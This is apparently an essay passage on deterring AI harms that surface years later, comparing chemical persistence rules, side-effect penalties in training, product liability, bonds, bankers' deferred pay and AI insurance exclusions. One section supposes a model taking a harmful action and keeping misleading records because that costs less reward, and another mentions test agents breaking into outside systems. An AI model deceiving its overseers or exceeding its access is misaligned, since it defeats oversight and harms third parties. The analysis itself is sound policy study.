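Chemical regulators sometimes restrict a substance before anyone has linked it to a particular injury, because a mistake with it would be hard to undo. The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, has a category for substances that are "very persistent and very bioaccumulative". A substance is very persistent if its half-life is more than 60 days in water, or more than 180 days in soil or sediment. It is very bioaccumulative, meaning that it builds up in living things, if it reaches concentrations in aquatic animals more than 5,000 times those in the surrounding water. Authorities can place a substance that meets both criteria on a list of substances that companies may use only with permission, without having to show that it is toxic.

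The half-life matters because it determines how much of the substance remains when someone finally discovers a problem. With steady releases, the amount in the environment levels off at

$$\text{stock} = \frac{\text{yearly release} \times \text{half-life in years}}{\ln 2}$$

For a half-life of 60 days, the accumulated amount is about three months' worth of releases. For a half-life of ten years, it is more than 14 years' worth, and half of it will remain a decade after a ban.

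PCBs would have met both conditions decades before anyone found infertile seals in the Baltic. CFCs would probably have passed as harmless, because they persist in the air, which the REACH thresholds don't cover, and build up very little in animals. The criteria suit substances that behave like those already known to cause harm, so they only partly make up for what a regulator doesn't know. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty that restricts persistent pollutants worldwide, uses similar thresholds but also requires evidence of possible harm. That avoids restricting harmless substances, but it delays action until someone has the evidence.

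An AI overseer could judge actions the way one might judge new chemicals, by how long their effects last, how far they spread and whether anyone can reverse them. The effects of a chatbot's bad restaurant tip are brief, limited and easy to reverse. But the effects can be lasting and hard to reverse when an agent rewrites a hospital's only copy of its records or when a model's weights are published.

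### Penalising side effects in training

Researchers have tried to build the same caution into the reward itself. The idea is to subtract a penalty for changes that are hard to undo, so that the agent maximises

$$r(s,a) - \lambda\, d(s,a)$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, $d$ measures how much the action closes off, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. In a simple test, an agent has to reach a goal and a box stands in its way. Pushing the box into a corner is quickest, but the agent can never get it out again. Say that the quick route earns 1 and makes 40% of the possible situations unreachable, while a longer route earns 0.9 and closes off nothing. With λ at 2, the quick route scores 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the agent goes the long way round. Nobody has to tell it that boxes matter.

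The methods differ mainly in how they measure $d$. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, compares the situations an agent can still reach after acting with those it could have reached by doing nothing. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, instead measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Turner's team later found, in a simple game, that even one randomly generated extra goal was enough to prevent many side effects.

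Like the persistence criteria, these penalties also discourage good changes that last, such as vaccinating a child or teaching her to read. If the penalty's weight is too high, the agent does nothing, and if it is too low, the agent causes the damage anyway. The experiments mostly used small grids and games, where researchers could see every side effect. In a hospital, someone would first have to decide which changes to measure.

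A penalty based on the next moment also misses delayed damage. When an agent drops a vase from a high window, nothing has broken yet. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing more, and compare that with what would happen if it had done nothing at all. The simulation has to cover only a few seconds of ordinary physics for the vase, but eight years for action A. If it leaves out the loss from A, the penalty is zero. CFCs would have been easier to catch because they began to build up in the air on the first day. An agent penalized for changing the composition of the atmosphere would have had a reason to stop releasing them decades before anyone suspected a danger to the ozone layer.

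## Liability for harm discovered years later

A liability law can make developers pay for whatever harm their products turn out to cause, and leave them to work out how to avoid it. The authorities then don't have to decide in advance which side effects to penalise. But payment for a late harm may not be due until year eight or later, and the prospect of paying affects what a developer does today only if the developer expects somebody to collect the money.

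### How a later payment enters today's decision

Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm its defective product causes, however careful it was, while a *negligence* rule makes it pay only if it took too little care. *Social Efficiency and Corporate Behavior* (1987) sets out the usual theory of how liability for defective products improves safety. In this theory, a producer keeps spending on safety until the next measure would cost more than the liability it avoids, and rivals that misjudge this balance lose business.

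The theory works well for action A. If the developer must pay for the loss in year eight and discounts future costs at 10% a year, the expected payment of 2 costs it 0.93 today. A is then worth only 0.07 to the developer, compared with 0.8 for B.

B is still the better choice if the developer expects to pay for at least 21% of the losses. But suppose a victim has an even chance of claiming in time, an even chance of proving the cause, and an even chance of finding a company that can pay. Only one claim in eight then succeeds, so the expected payment falls to 0.12 and A becomes the better choice, worth 0.88. Even a certain payment may not influence managers who expect to leave before it is due.

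### Claims that expire too early

If the time limit for a claim runs from exposure, it can end before the victim falls ill. New York counted this way until 1986, when its legislature changed the rule for toxic substances. The legislature also gave people harmed by five of these substances, including DES and asbestos, one year to bring claims that had already expired.

Under the *discovery rule*, the time limit for suing starts only when the injured person knows, or should reasonably know, about the injury and its cause. Many countries combine this with a *long-stop*, a fixed date after which nobody can bring a claim, even if the harm could not have been discovered by then.

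The European Union's new law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), sets two time limits. An injured person has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and which company is liable. Her right to compensation also normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if she couldn't sue within ten because a personal injury was slow to appear.

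A 25-year limit would have been long enough for most DES daughters, whose cancers appeared after about 20 years, but not for mesothelioma, which takes about 40. In the earlier example, Action A's losses took eight years to appear, three more to be noticed and another two to be traced. Someone harmed by the first use would learn the cause in year 13, three years after the ordinary limit expired. The extension might not help her, even if the loss counted as an injury, because the injury appeared in year eight and only its cause remained unknown. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* describes the extension as being for symptoms that are slow to emerge. A court could read it more generously, but the wording favours victims whose injuries appear late over those whose injuries take a long time to explain.

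The starting date also matters because a model can stay in service for years after its release, whereas people usually take a pill soon after it is sold. If the ten years run from the release and the harm takes eight years to appear, anyone harmed by a use more than two years after release will be too late to claim. A "substantial modification" restarts the period. Where safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it changes what the product does in an unforeseen way and also creates or increases a danger. A long series of small updates might never qualify.

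Britain may adopt similar limits. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) asked whether the present ten-year long-stop is too short for latent harm, and whether it suits software that producers keep updating. The commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026. In *Product liability*, the commission proposes a 25-year long-stop for latent harm and a new period whenever a producer substantially modifies a product. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the commission expects to publish final recommendations late that year.

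There are good reasons to set a final date for claims. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a legal guide, lists the usual ones: memories fade, documents go missing, companies reorganise and insurance becomes more expensive. It argues in response that modern record-keeping makes old claims manageable and that British courts already hear cases about diseases that take years to appear. The argument about record-keeping is weaker for AI systems if companies delete their logs after six months, as EU law often allows.

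Extending the time limit on claims probably helps victims more than it deters developers. At a 10% discount rate, a payment due in ten years costs a company 39% of its face value today, and one due in 25 years costs 9%.

### What the European directive covers

The directive counts software as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under a 1985 law, which has no 25-year extension. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

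Only people can claim compensation, not companies. They can claim for death, personal injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property or data, with exceptions for things used for work. Compensation includes financial losses that result from these harms, such as lost wages after an injury, but not financial loss on its own.

| Late harm | Covered, if a defect caused it? | Latest claim after release |
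|---|---|---|
| Cancer that an AI tool missed | Yes | 25 years |
| Depression diagnosed after years of chatbot use | Yes | 25 years |
| Loneliness without a recognised illness | No | None |
| Family photographs destroyed by flawed software | Yes | 10 years |
| A hospital's corrupted patient records | No | None |
| A doctor's loss of skill | No | None |
| People's loss of influence over institutions | No | None |

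The 25-year entries apply only if the harm's latency prevented an earlier claim. National negligence and contract laws, which have their own time limits, may cover some of the other losses.

The Polish colonoscopy study, in which doctors found fewer growths with the AI switched off, shows how hard it can be to fit a late harm into these rules. A patient who later developed cancer would have to argue that the tool was defective because of its effect on her doctor, even though it had worked as promised whenever he used it. She might do better to sue the hospital for failing to keep its doctors in practice.

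A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that scientific knowledge when the product was released was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. That defence would have helped an asbestos company facing mesothelioma claims over products sold in the 1930s. It should be harder to use for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the directive's test also covers what people could discover while the manufacturer still controlled the product. Countries can remove the defence for particular kinds of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest.

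The defence that a defect was undiscoverable depends on what anyone could have discovered, so a developer gains little by avoiding research that outsiders could do. But outsiders can't look for a defect that shows only in the developer's private logs. A developer who studies those logs may produce evidence for future claimants, and might avoid doing so by deleting the logs. Liability can therefore discourage the monitoring that would reveal a late harm.

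### Paying by market share

DES daughters often knew which drug had injured them but not which company had made it, because many companies had sold DES and few records remained by the time the daughters fell ill. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell and Maureen Rogers alleged that DES had given them cancer but couldn't name the maker of the pills their mothers took.

In 1980 the California Supreme Court let such claims go ahead under a new rule, *market-share liability*. Each company would pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it could prove it had not made the particular dose. *Diethylstilbestrol and the Birth of Market-Share Liability* calls the decision a "watershed victory", though some other DES daughters' lawsuits failed.

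The rule often makes a company pay people it didn't injure, but the total it pays can still match the harm it caused. Suppose 1,000 women each suffer $1 million of harm, and one company sold 30% of the pills. It probably injured about 300 of the women. Under the rule, it pays each of the 1,000 women $300,000, or $300 million in all, which is what it would pay to compensate its own 300 victims in full.

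Market-share liability depends on every company's product being equally dangerous, which is unlikely for AI models. Suppose two developers have 100,000 users each, and one developer's model injures 3% of its users while the other's injures 1%, for a total of 4,000 injuries. Because their market shares are equal, each developer pays for 2,000 injuries, so the careful one pays for twice as many as it caused. If the careless developer then reduces its rate to 1%, it prevents 2,000 injuries but saves the cost of only 1,000. In general, a company with a tenth of the market keeps only a tenth of the savings from making its product safer. *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, a critique in the *California Law Review*, also concluded that the approach could have significant social costs.

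People harmed by an AI may find it easier to identify its maker than to prove that it caused the harm. A person usually knows which chatbot she used for five years, but not whether it made her depressed. Courts in many countries ask whether the product more likely than not caused the injury. Asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by five, so it caused about four out of five lung cancers among exposed non-smokers, and each of those patients could meet that test. If a chatbot raised its users' rate of depression from 10% to 11%, it would have caused only one in 11 of their cases. Among a million users, that would be 10,000 extra cases, but none of those people could show from the statistics alone that the chatbot probably caused their depression.

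Market-share liability divides damages among companies once a court accepts that the product caused the injury, so it doesn't help a plaintiff prove causation. The EU directive lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, in some cases that are difficult to prove.

### When the company cannot pay

A victim who proves her case in time may still not be paid in full if the company lacks the money. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 when it faced about 16,500 lawsuits and expected many more. The trust that was set up to pay its victims soon ran short of money, and since 1995 it has paid 10% or less of the value of most claims. By 2011 about 100 American companies had gone bankrupt at least partly because of asbestos.

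Bankruptcy also weakens deterrence long before it happens. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that a company treats any liability above its assets as if it equalled its assets. If $p$ is the chance of the harm, $D$ its cost and $y$ the company's assets, the expected penalty is

$$p \times \min(D, y)$$

Suppose a company with $20 million in assets has a 2% chance of causing $100 million in harm. The expected harm is $2 million, but the company can lose at most $20 million, so its expected penalty is only $0.4 million. It would therefore refuse to spend $1 million to eliminate the risk, even though doing so would prevent $2 million in expected harm.

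Delay reduces the expected penalty further, because victims can collect only from the money the company has when they sue. If a small company has a 10% chance of closing each year, it has a 43% chance of surviving until year eight, so its expected penalty falls to about $0.17 million, even without discounting. The owners may also have taken out the profits by then.

Shavell finds that a negligence rule suffers less from this problem than strict liability. Suppose a precaution costs the company $0.3 million and halves the risk to 1%. Under strict liability, the precaution reduces the company's expected liability by 1% of $20 million, or $0.2 million, so the company doesn't take it. Under a negligence rule, if the precaution meets the standard of due care, taking it removes the company's entire expected liability of $0.4 million, so the company takes it. But the court has to decide what counts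 as due care, which is difficult for a harm nobody has yet seen.

Insurance could pay the victims, but a company with few assets has less reason to buy it. In this example, full cover at a fair price costs $2 million, and four-fifths of that pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Insurance also gives a company less reason to be careful if the insurer can't tell how careful it is. That would be especially hard to judge in AI training, where a small change in the reward might matter more than any safety equipment the insurer could inspect.

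### Moving the danger into a smaller firm

A large company can take advantage of limits on liability by handing its most dangerous work to a small one. In 1973 Allied Chemical contracted out production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small firm run by two former Allied employees. Alberini and Austin report in *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (1999) that Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant and that both companies illegally discharged the chemical into a river. The US Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million when the firm was worth $32.

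Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argue that late harms make it particularly attractive for companies to divest dangerous work. The damages can be very large, and the years between exposure and disease give a company many ways to avoid paying them. They analysed the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980, when workers were gaining more scope to sue over occupational disease. They link the change in liability rules to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky industries, and conclude that companies may have been divesting dangerous work on a significant scale.

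Other changes could have produced a similar pattern, and a count of new firms can't show why each one started. Federal workplace safety inspections began in 1971, so companies might have been avoiding regulation as well as lawsuits. Hazardous processes are often specialised, and large manufacturers may also have contracted out specialised work because small firms did it more cheaply.

Later research on pollution supports part of the argument. Alberini and Austin compared chemical spills across American states from 1987 to 1995, when the number of states with strict liability for cleaning up contaminated sites rose from 27 to 40. A simple comparison is misleading because states with worse spills were more likely to adopt strict liability. After allowing for this, they found that strict liability reduced the severity of spills. They also found evidence consistent with large firms passing risky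 work to small ones. A later version of their paper, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, reports that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes but had not necessarily become more numerous.

That makes it more plausible that dangerous work moves to small firms than that the number of small firms grows overall. Spills are also noticed much sooner than cancers, so these results may understate how companies respond when they expect decades to pass before anyone sues. But most large companies have a brand and other businesses to protect, which makes deliberate insolvency less attractive.

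Courts can sometimes hold a company responsible for a hazardous business even after it has transferred that business to another company. In 1997, Monsanto moved its chemicals business, including liabilities for PCBs, into a new company, Solutia. Solutia went bankrupt in 2003, but that year Monsanto helped pay a settlement of about $700 million with residents of Anniston, Alabama.

A developer could similarly let small companies sell its model for risky uses. The European directive makes this less effective by letting victims sue the maker of a defective component, which can include a model inside another company's product. If several companies are liable, the victim can seek full compensation from any of them, and contracts between the companies can't remove the victim's rights. The developer could still argue that its model was sound and that the small company used it badly.

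### Managers who have moved on

Liability can also fail to influence decision-makers even if the company survives and pays in full. Suppose 15% of managers leave each year. A manager who chooses action A today then has a 27% chance of still being there when the losses begin in year eight. If her bonus depends on this year's profit, she is paid for the 1 that A earns, and her successor probably deals with the claims.

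Shareholders could correct this if they foresaw the claims. The share price would fall as soon as the company chose A, so a manager who owned shares would lose money. But shareholders would need to know that the model takes action A and forecast that A does harm, and the overseer lacked that forecast. The manager may know more than the shareholders but has little reason to tell them.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

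The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The directive would have helped claimants get evidence and prove causation in national claims that require proof of fault. Such claims can cover losses outside the product directive, such as discrimination by a hiring system.

In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to bring back the withdrawn AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and asked for a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook,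 although parts of it are not yet in force.

The debate followed incidents in which AI agents under test broke into outside organisations' systems. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, describes politicians' concern that neither the public nor businesses are fully protected when companies' experiments cause harm. This is a real gap, because a model under test may not yet be on the market. But a break-in, like an exploding charger, soon has an identifiable victim, unlike harm discovered years later.

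Reviving the 2022 proposal unchanged would help less with harm discovered years later. It left time limits to national law and did nothing to ensure that a company could still pay when a claim arrived. The easier access to evidence it offered would help only if the evidence still existed.

### Who pays when the model and its logs are gone?

Suppose a clinic uses an AI tool, first sold in 2027, that misses a growth in a patient's scan in 2030. The developer retires the model in 2031, the clinic closes, and both delete their logs. The patient learns in 2038 that she has cancer. Under the European directive, she could have until 2052 to sue because her illness was latent.

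If the developer still exists, the patient can sue it, but she has to show that the tool was defective. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, which doesn't include logs it no longer has. The scan might survive in her medical records, but without the old model, an expert may be unable to show what the tool reported or whether the clinic's doctor ignored a correct warning.

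If the developer has closed too, she can claim against the maker of a defective component. For a tool from outside the EU, the importer or the developer's authorised representative may also be liable. A distributor is liable only if it can't identify one of these companies or its own supplier within a month of her asking. Each of these businesses could also have closed by 2038, and the smaller ones might never have had enough money to pay.

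The directive allows, but doesn't require, countries to compensate victims through a special scheme when the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, preferably without using public money. American states have done something similar for pollution. Alberini and Austin report that by 1995, 45 states had laws that gave them powers over contaminated sites and a way to fund the clean-up when the polluter was gone.

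A scheme for AI could charge developers according to how much people use their models, and pay victims without having to find out which version harmed them. As with market-share liability, a developer that made its model safer would receive only part of the benefit. A country that waited until 2038 to start charging would collect nothing from developers that had already closed. Without such a scheme, the patient, her insurer and the public health service would bear the cost.

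## Deferred pay, clawbacks and bonds

The patient with the missed growth has nobody to sue in 2038 because the developer has closed and its money is gone. An authority or an employer can avoid this by keeping some of the money at risk from the start. *Deferred pay* is pay that an employee earns now but receives years later. The employer can cancel it in the meantime, which bankers call *malus*. A *clawback* is a demand that an employee return pay already received. An *assurance bond* is money that a company deposits before an activity starts and gets back only if no harm appears.

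| Arrangement | Who holds the money during the wait | If harm appears | Who must still be within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred pay | The employer | The employer cancels the payment | The employer |
| Clawback | The employee | The employer demands repayment | Both |
| Assurance bond | A public authority or a bank | The authority spends it on repair or compensation | Nobody else |

Each arrangement also needs an agreed test for harm and a date after which the money can no longer be taken. Action A is identified as the cause of harm only in year 13, so the date would have to be later than that. A bond that ended in year 10 would go back to the developer while losses were occurring.

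### What a deposit costs

Suppose a product might cause $100 million of harm in year ten. If the deposit earns 4% interest, the developer must hand over

$$\frac{100}{1.04^{10}} \approx 67.6$$

or about $68 million, today. If the chance of harm is 2%, a fair insurance premium is 2% of that, or about $1.4 million. The bond is fifty times as large because one company has to cover the whole loss, while an insurer can collect premiums from fifty.

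The developer will probably get its deposit back with interest, so the bond's cost is mostly from losing the use of the money for ten years. That cost depends on the return the developer's investors expect.

| Return investors expect | Average cost of the bond, in today's money |
|---|---|
| 4% | $1.4 million |
| 8% | $22 million |
| 12% | $36 million |
| 20% | $52 million |

Investors usually expect a higher return from a start-up than from an established company, so the same bond costs the start-up more even if its product is just as safe. A start-up with $20 million couldn't post the bond. It could pay a surety company to guarantee the payment, but the surety will want collateral if it doubts the start-up could repay it. A large bond would tend to leave the market to companies that can pay for the harm they cause, but it would also shut out some small developers with safer products.

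The insurer may face more claims than its premiums can cover. Fifty premiums of $1.4 million grow to a total of $100 million by year ten, enough to pay for one loss. If the fifty risks are independent, there is a 26% chance of two or more losses, so the insurer needs capital of its own. If all fifty products run on the same flawed model, there is a 2% chance that they all cause harm together. The average loss is the same in both cases, but if the harm occurs, the insurer would have $100 million to meet $5 billion in claims.

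### Bonds for harms without a known probability

An insurer has to estimate the probability of harm to set a fair premium. Perrings's *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research* considers activities with no historical precedent, where nobody has the observations needed to estimate that probability. If the chance of harm in the example could be anywhere from 0.2% to 20%, the fair premium could range from $0.14 million to $13.5 million. The bond stays at $68 million because it depends only on the size of the worst loss.

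This is much of the appeal of the scheme Costanza and Perrings proposed in 1990 in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*. They thought existing environmental regulation led to legal confrontation and obfuscation, and discouraged long-term solutions. Under their scheme, a company would deposit an amount equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage it might cause. The authority would return part of the deposit whenever the company showed that the worst case was smaller than previously estimated.

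A company would then have a reason to pay for research. If a study showed that the worst loss was $40 million instead of $100 million, the developer in the example could recover about $41 million of its deposit. Under liability, the same study might only give claimants evidence. But the developer would still gain from publishing reassuring results and hiding alarming ones, so someone else would have to choose the researchers or check their work.

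The scheme also relies on someone thinking of the worst case. An authority setting a bond for CFCs in 1965 might have asked only for enough to cover a few refrigerator leaks. Cornwell and Costanza (1994) gathered early evidence on how companies would respond to bonds by having people run a simulated firm in a computer game. Those players had much less at stake than a company whose money is tied up for decades.

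### Oil wells with too little money behind them

Governments have used simpler bonds for decades to make sure oil companies plug their wells and restore the land. This is easier than dealing with late harm from AI, because everyone knows what the work is, roughly when it is due and which company should do it.

Bonds for wells on US federal land have nevertheless been far too small. The Bureau of Land Management, which oversees these wells, set its minimum bonds in 1951 and 1960 and didn't change them until 2024. GAO's *Oil and Gas* (2019), a report by the US government's auditor, found that bonds averaged $2,207 a well in 2008 and $2,122 in 2018. It also found that 84% of the bonds GAO could link to wells were probably too small to pay for cleaning up all the wells they covered. In less than two years the bureau had identified 89 newly orphaned wells that it would have to pay to clean up.

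By 2023 the average bond had risen to $3,873 a well, while cleaning up a well cost $71,000 on average, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers*. The old minimum of $25,000 covered all of an operator's wells in a state. An operator with 100 wells could deposit $250 a well and leave about $7.1 million in clean-up costs.

In 2024 the bureau raised the minimum bond from $10,000 to $150,000 for a single lease and to $500,000 for all of an operator's leases in a state. For the operator with 100 wells, the statewide minimum is still only $5,000 a well. ProPublica's *Oil Companies Must Set Aside More Money to Plug Wells* put the national shortfall well into the tens of billions of dollars, including wells outside federal land.

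Even that increase may not last. The Bureau of Land Management's *Extension of phase-in deadline for federal onshore oil and gas statewide bonds* gave existing operators another year, until June 2027, to reach the new minimum for statewide bonds. In June 2026 the bureau proposed going back to the old amounts. Its *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026) argues that many small operators cannot get the larger bonds because of high premiums and demands for collateral. It accepts that smaller bonds could weaken the incentive to clean up, but the bureau expects to manage this by reviewing bonds at least every five years and raising those that are too low. The bureau could also require larger bonds under the old rules, but 82% of bonds stayed at the minimum.

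Taxpayers for Common Sense, which campaigns against the change, estimates that it would expose taxpayers to $6.2 billion in costs if every operator walked away. That is the worst case, so the likely cost is much lower. *The oil well bonding system is broken* (Reynolds, 2026) reports that a rule proposed in Utah would instead set stricter terms for riskier companies. This would spare small operators that are financially sound, if the state can identify them.

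Bonds can be useful even when they are too small. James Boyd reviewed American rules of this kind and concluded that on the whole they significantly improve deterrence, enforcement and cost recovery. But the history of oil wells gives little reason to expect that an authority would demand $68 million from an AI developer for a harm nobody has yet observed, and keep requiring it for ten years despite complaints that the money is needed elsewhere.

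### Bankers' bonuses

Deferred pay and clawbacks target managers who take their bonuses and leave before the losses appear. Regulators imposed them on banks after the 2007–08 financial crisis because they concluded that short-term bonuses had encouraged excessive risk-taking.

Britain introduced its rules in 2010, and in 2016 it lengthened the minimum deferral to five or seven years for some senior staff. In October 2025 it cut the minimum to four years for everyone covered. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Remuneration Reform* (2025) justified four years with an analysis of how long bad outcomes had taken to come to light. Fewer than half had emerged within three years and 70% within four. The other 30% would come to light after the bonus had been paid, and the true share is probably higher because the analysis counted only outcomes already discovered. Clawback lasts longer, from seven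 to ten years, but the banker may have spent the money by then.

There is some evidence that such rules make companies more cautious. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, found that after 2010, British banks' contribution to systemic risk (the danger that one firm's trouble spreads through the financial system) rose less than that of other British companies. More bank chief executives also left without being forced out. Other reforms affected banks in the same years, so the pay rules may not fully explain these changes. Babenko, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Clawback Provisions and Firm Risk*, link clawback provisions to steadier share prices and more conservative investment. Share prices reflect risks to shareholders, though, so a company's share price can stay steady while its product slowly harms other people.

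Deferring pay for longer costs employers more. If a manager discounts future money at 10% a year, her employer must promise her about $214,000 in eight years to match a $100,000 bonus today. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022) found that at six large British banks, total pay rose more for staff whose minimum deferral increased in 2016 than for their colleagues. The banks also nearly halved the share of these staff members' bonuses that they deferred beyond the legal minimum, although that share had been small. Promotions and new accountability rules could explain part of the rise in pay.

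Theoretical work gives reason to doubt that deferral reliably reduces risk. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) points out that shareholders design bankers' pay. If they profit from a risk, for example because they expect a government bailout, they can respond to a deferral rule by changing salaries or the size of bonuses. In the paper's model, moderate deferral reliably reduces risk only among staff who could easily get good jobs elsewhere, and very long deferral always backfires. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp would first require shareholders to put up more of their own money. In simulations by Jokivuolle, Keppo and Yuan, deferral barely changed bankers' risk-taking, while a cap on bonuses could reduce it.

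Deferral can also fail because a manager can't lose more than her pay. Suppose she earns a bonus of $100,000 for choosing action A and $80,000 for choosing B, and forfeits the whole bonus if A causes a loss. With a 2% chance of loss, A is still worth $98,000 to her. She would prefer B only if the chance of loss exceeded 20%.

When an AI developer's managers decide how a model will behave in a million conversations, a 2% loss rate makes some losses practically certain. A manager who foresaw them would expect to forfeit her bonus, so she would choose B. Deferral therefore suits decisions about training better than a single large bet, as long as the money is still at risk when the harm comes to light. Britain's four-year deferral and a ten-year clawback would both end too soon for action A.

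### Insurers begin to exclude AI

Small developers could avoid the $68 million bond if they could buy insurance instead of depositing cash. But in 2025 and 2026 American insurers were moving towards covering less. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI from a business's general liability policy. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third excludes injuries and damage caused by a company's products or completed work.

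Verisk's exclusions define generative AI broadly, as a machine-based system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses" (quoted in Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). That would include almost any chatbot or coding agent. The insurer W. R. Berkley went further in 2025 with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. AIG and Great American have also asked regulators for permission to limit their AI liability, S&P Global reports. Some insurers explicitly cover AI, but the law firm Fenwick finds that exclusions are more common.

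Nobody yet knows how many insurers will use the new wording. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided market in which most policies don't mention AI, leaving insurers and policyholders to argue over a claim later. The start-up Testudo wants to sell the cover that others are dropping. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has argued for narrower wording because a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

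Insurers have reason to be wary of AI even if it never causes a late injury. Most AI lawsuits so far concern matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, where the injured party soon learns of the harm. Insurance Journal cites a count showing that AI lawsuits rose more than tenfold between 2021 and 2025. The exclusions are therefore not comparable to the decision of American and Canadian insurers to stop covering asbestos workers by 1918, when those workers were already falling ill.

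The exclusions could still leave victims unpaid if their harms appear late. Many professional liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. An insurer could cover a developer's AI work in 2027, add an exclusion in 2032, and owe nothing when the claims arrive in 2035. An authority that accepted insurance in place of a deposit would have to require cover that lasts as long as the harms could take to appear.

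### Why a model's reward cannot be clawed back

A bank can penalize a banker by withholding her bonus because she wants the money. A model's reward is only a number that the training program uses to adjust the model's weights. After the adjustment, the developer has nothing left to withhold or recover.

In year eight, the developer can give action A a lower score and retrain, but this corrects only the model in use at that time, not the earlier models that took the action.

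A penalty also deters people in advance, because they expect it. Retraining could deter a model in the same way only if the model predicted in year one that the developer would discover the harm in year eight, and chose differently as a result. Ordinary training gives a model no practice at this, since no episode lasts long enough to include the penalty. The developer could add late penalties to simulated episodes, but it would have to know which actions to penalise. If it knew that, it could give A a low score on the first day instead.

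Even a model that acted to avoid later correction might not behave well. It could choose B, which gives 0.2 less immediate reward, or take A and keep misleading records. If keeping misleading records reduced its reward by less than 0.2, it would get more reward by misleading. Bankers are also tempted to hide losses, but an AI agent may write most of the records that an investigator would use. MONA would remove the incentive to mislead by leaving later rewards out of training, but this would also remove any deterrent effect of later penalties.

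The nearest equivalent to a bond is to give a new model few permissions and add more as its record improves. This limits the damage the model can do, which is reason enough to do it. As an incentive, it has the same weakness as retraining, because a model seeking more permissions would benefit from a clean record however it got one.

### Holding back part of the price

Putting money at risk can still influence the people who train, sell and use a model, because they can anticipate a loss years ahead and change what they do today, including what they reward. It works best when both sides can name the harm and agree on how to measure it.

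Suppose a hospital pays $1 million a year for an AI tool that spots growths during colonoscopies, and holds back $200,000 of each payment for three years. The developer receives that money only if the doctors' detection rate without the tool has not fallen by six percentage points or more, the size of the fall in the Polish study. The hospital would need about 800 examinations without AI from before the tool arrived and 800 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall that large. An outsider should do the counting, because the hospital keeps the money if its doctors get worse.

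The developer would then have a reason to build a tool that keeps doctors practised at finding growths, perhaps by asking them to look before it shows its own findings. The hospital could defer part of its managers' bonuses and make that part depend on the same measurement, so that managers don't cut practice time to save money. The contract would not protect against a harm that neither side had thought to measure.

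## Who has to prove what before and after approval

The colonoscopy contract covers a fall in doctors' skill because both sides agreed in advance to measure it. When nobody has agreed to look for a harm, a legal rule has to determine who must look and who loses if the evidence is missing. This rule, the *burden of proof*, matters especially for late harm because most of the evidence doesn't exist yet at the time of the decision.

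### Evidence, strength of proof and the default

A burden-of-proof rule sets who has to produce the evidence, how strong it must be, and what happens if there is too little of it. Lawmakers can decide each of these separately.

American drug law before 1962 shows how much depends on what happens if the regulator does nothing. A company had to submit evidence of safety, but it could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer who kept thalidomide off the American market, had to keep telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a new drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it. Congress also required companies to show that their drugs work, which the makers of DES had not had to do in 1947.

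How strong the proof must be can matter just as much. Suppose a product is worth $50 million and would do $1 billion of damage if it turned out to be harmful. Its expected damage exceeds its value once the chance of harm passes 5%. But a regulator who may act only when harm is more likely than not has to allow the product even at a 40% chance of harm, when the expected damage is $400 million.

### Why a company may prefer not to test

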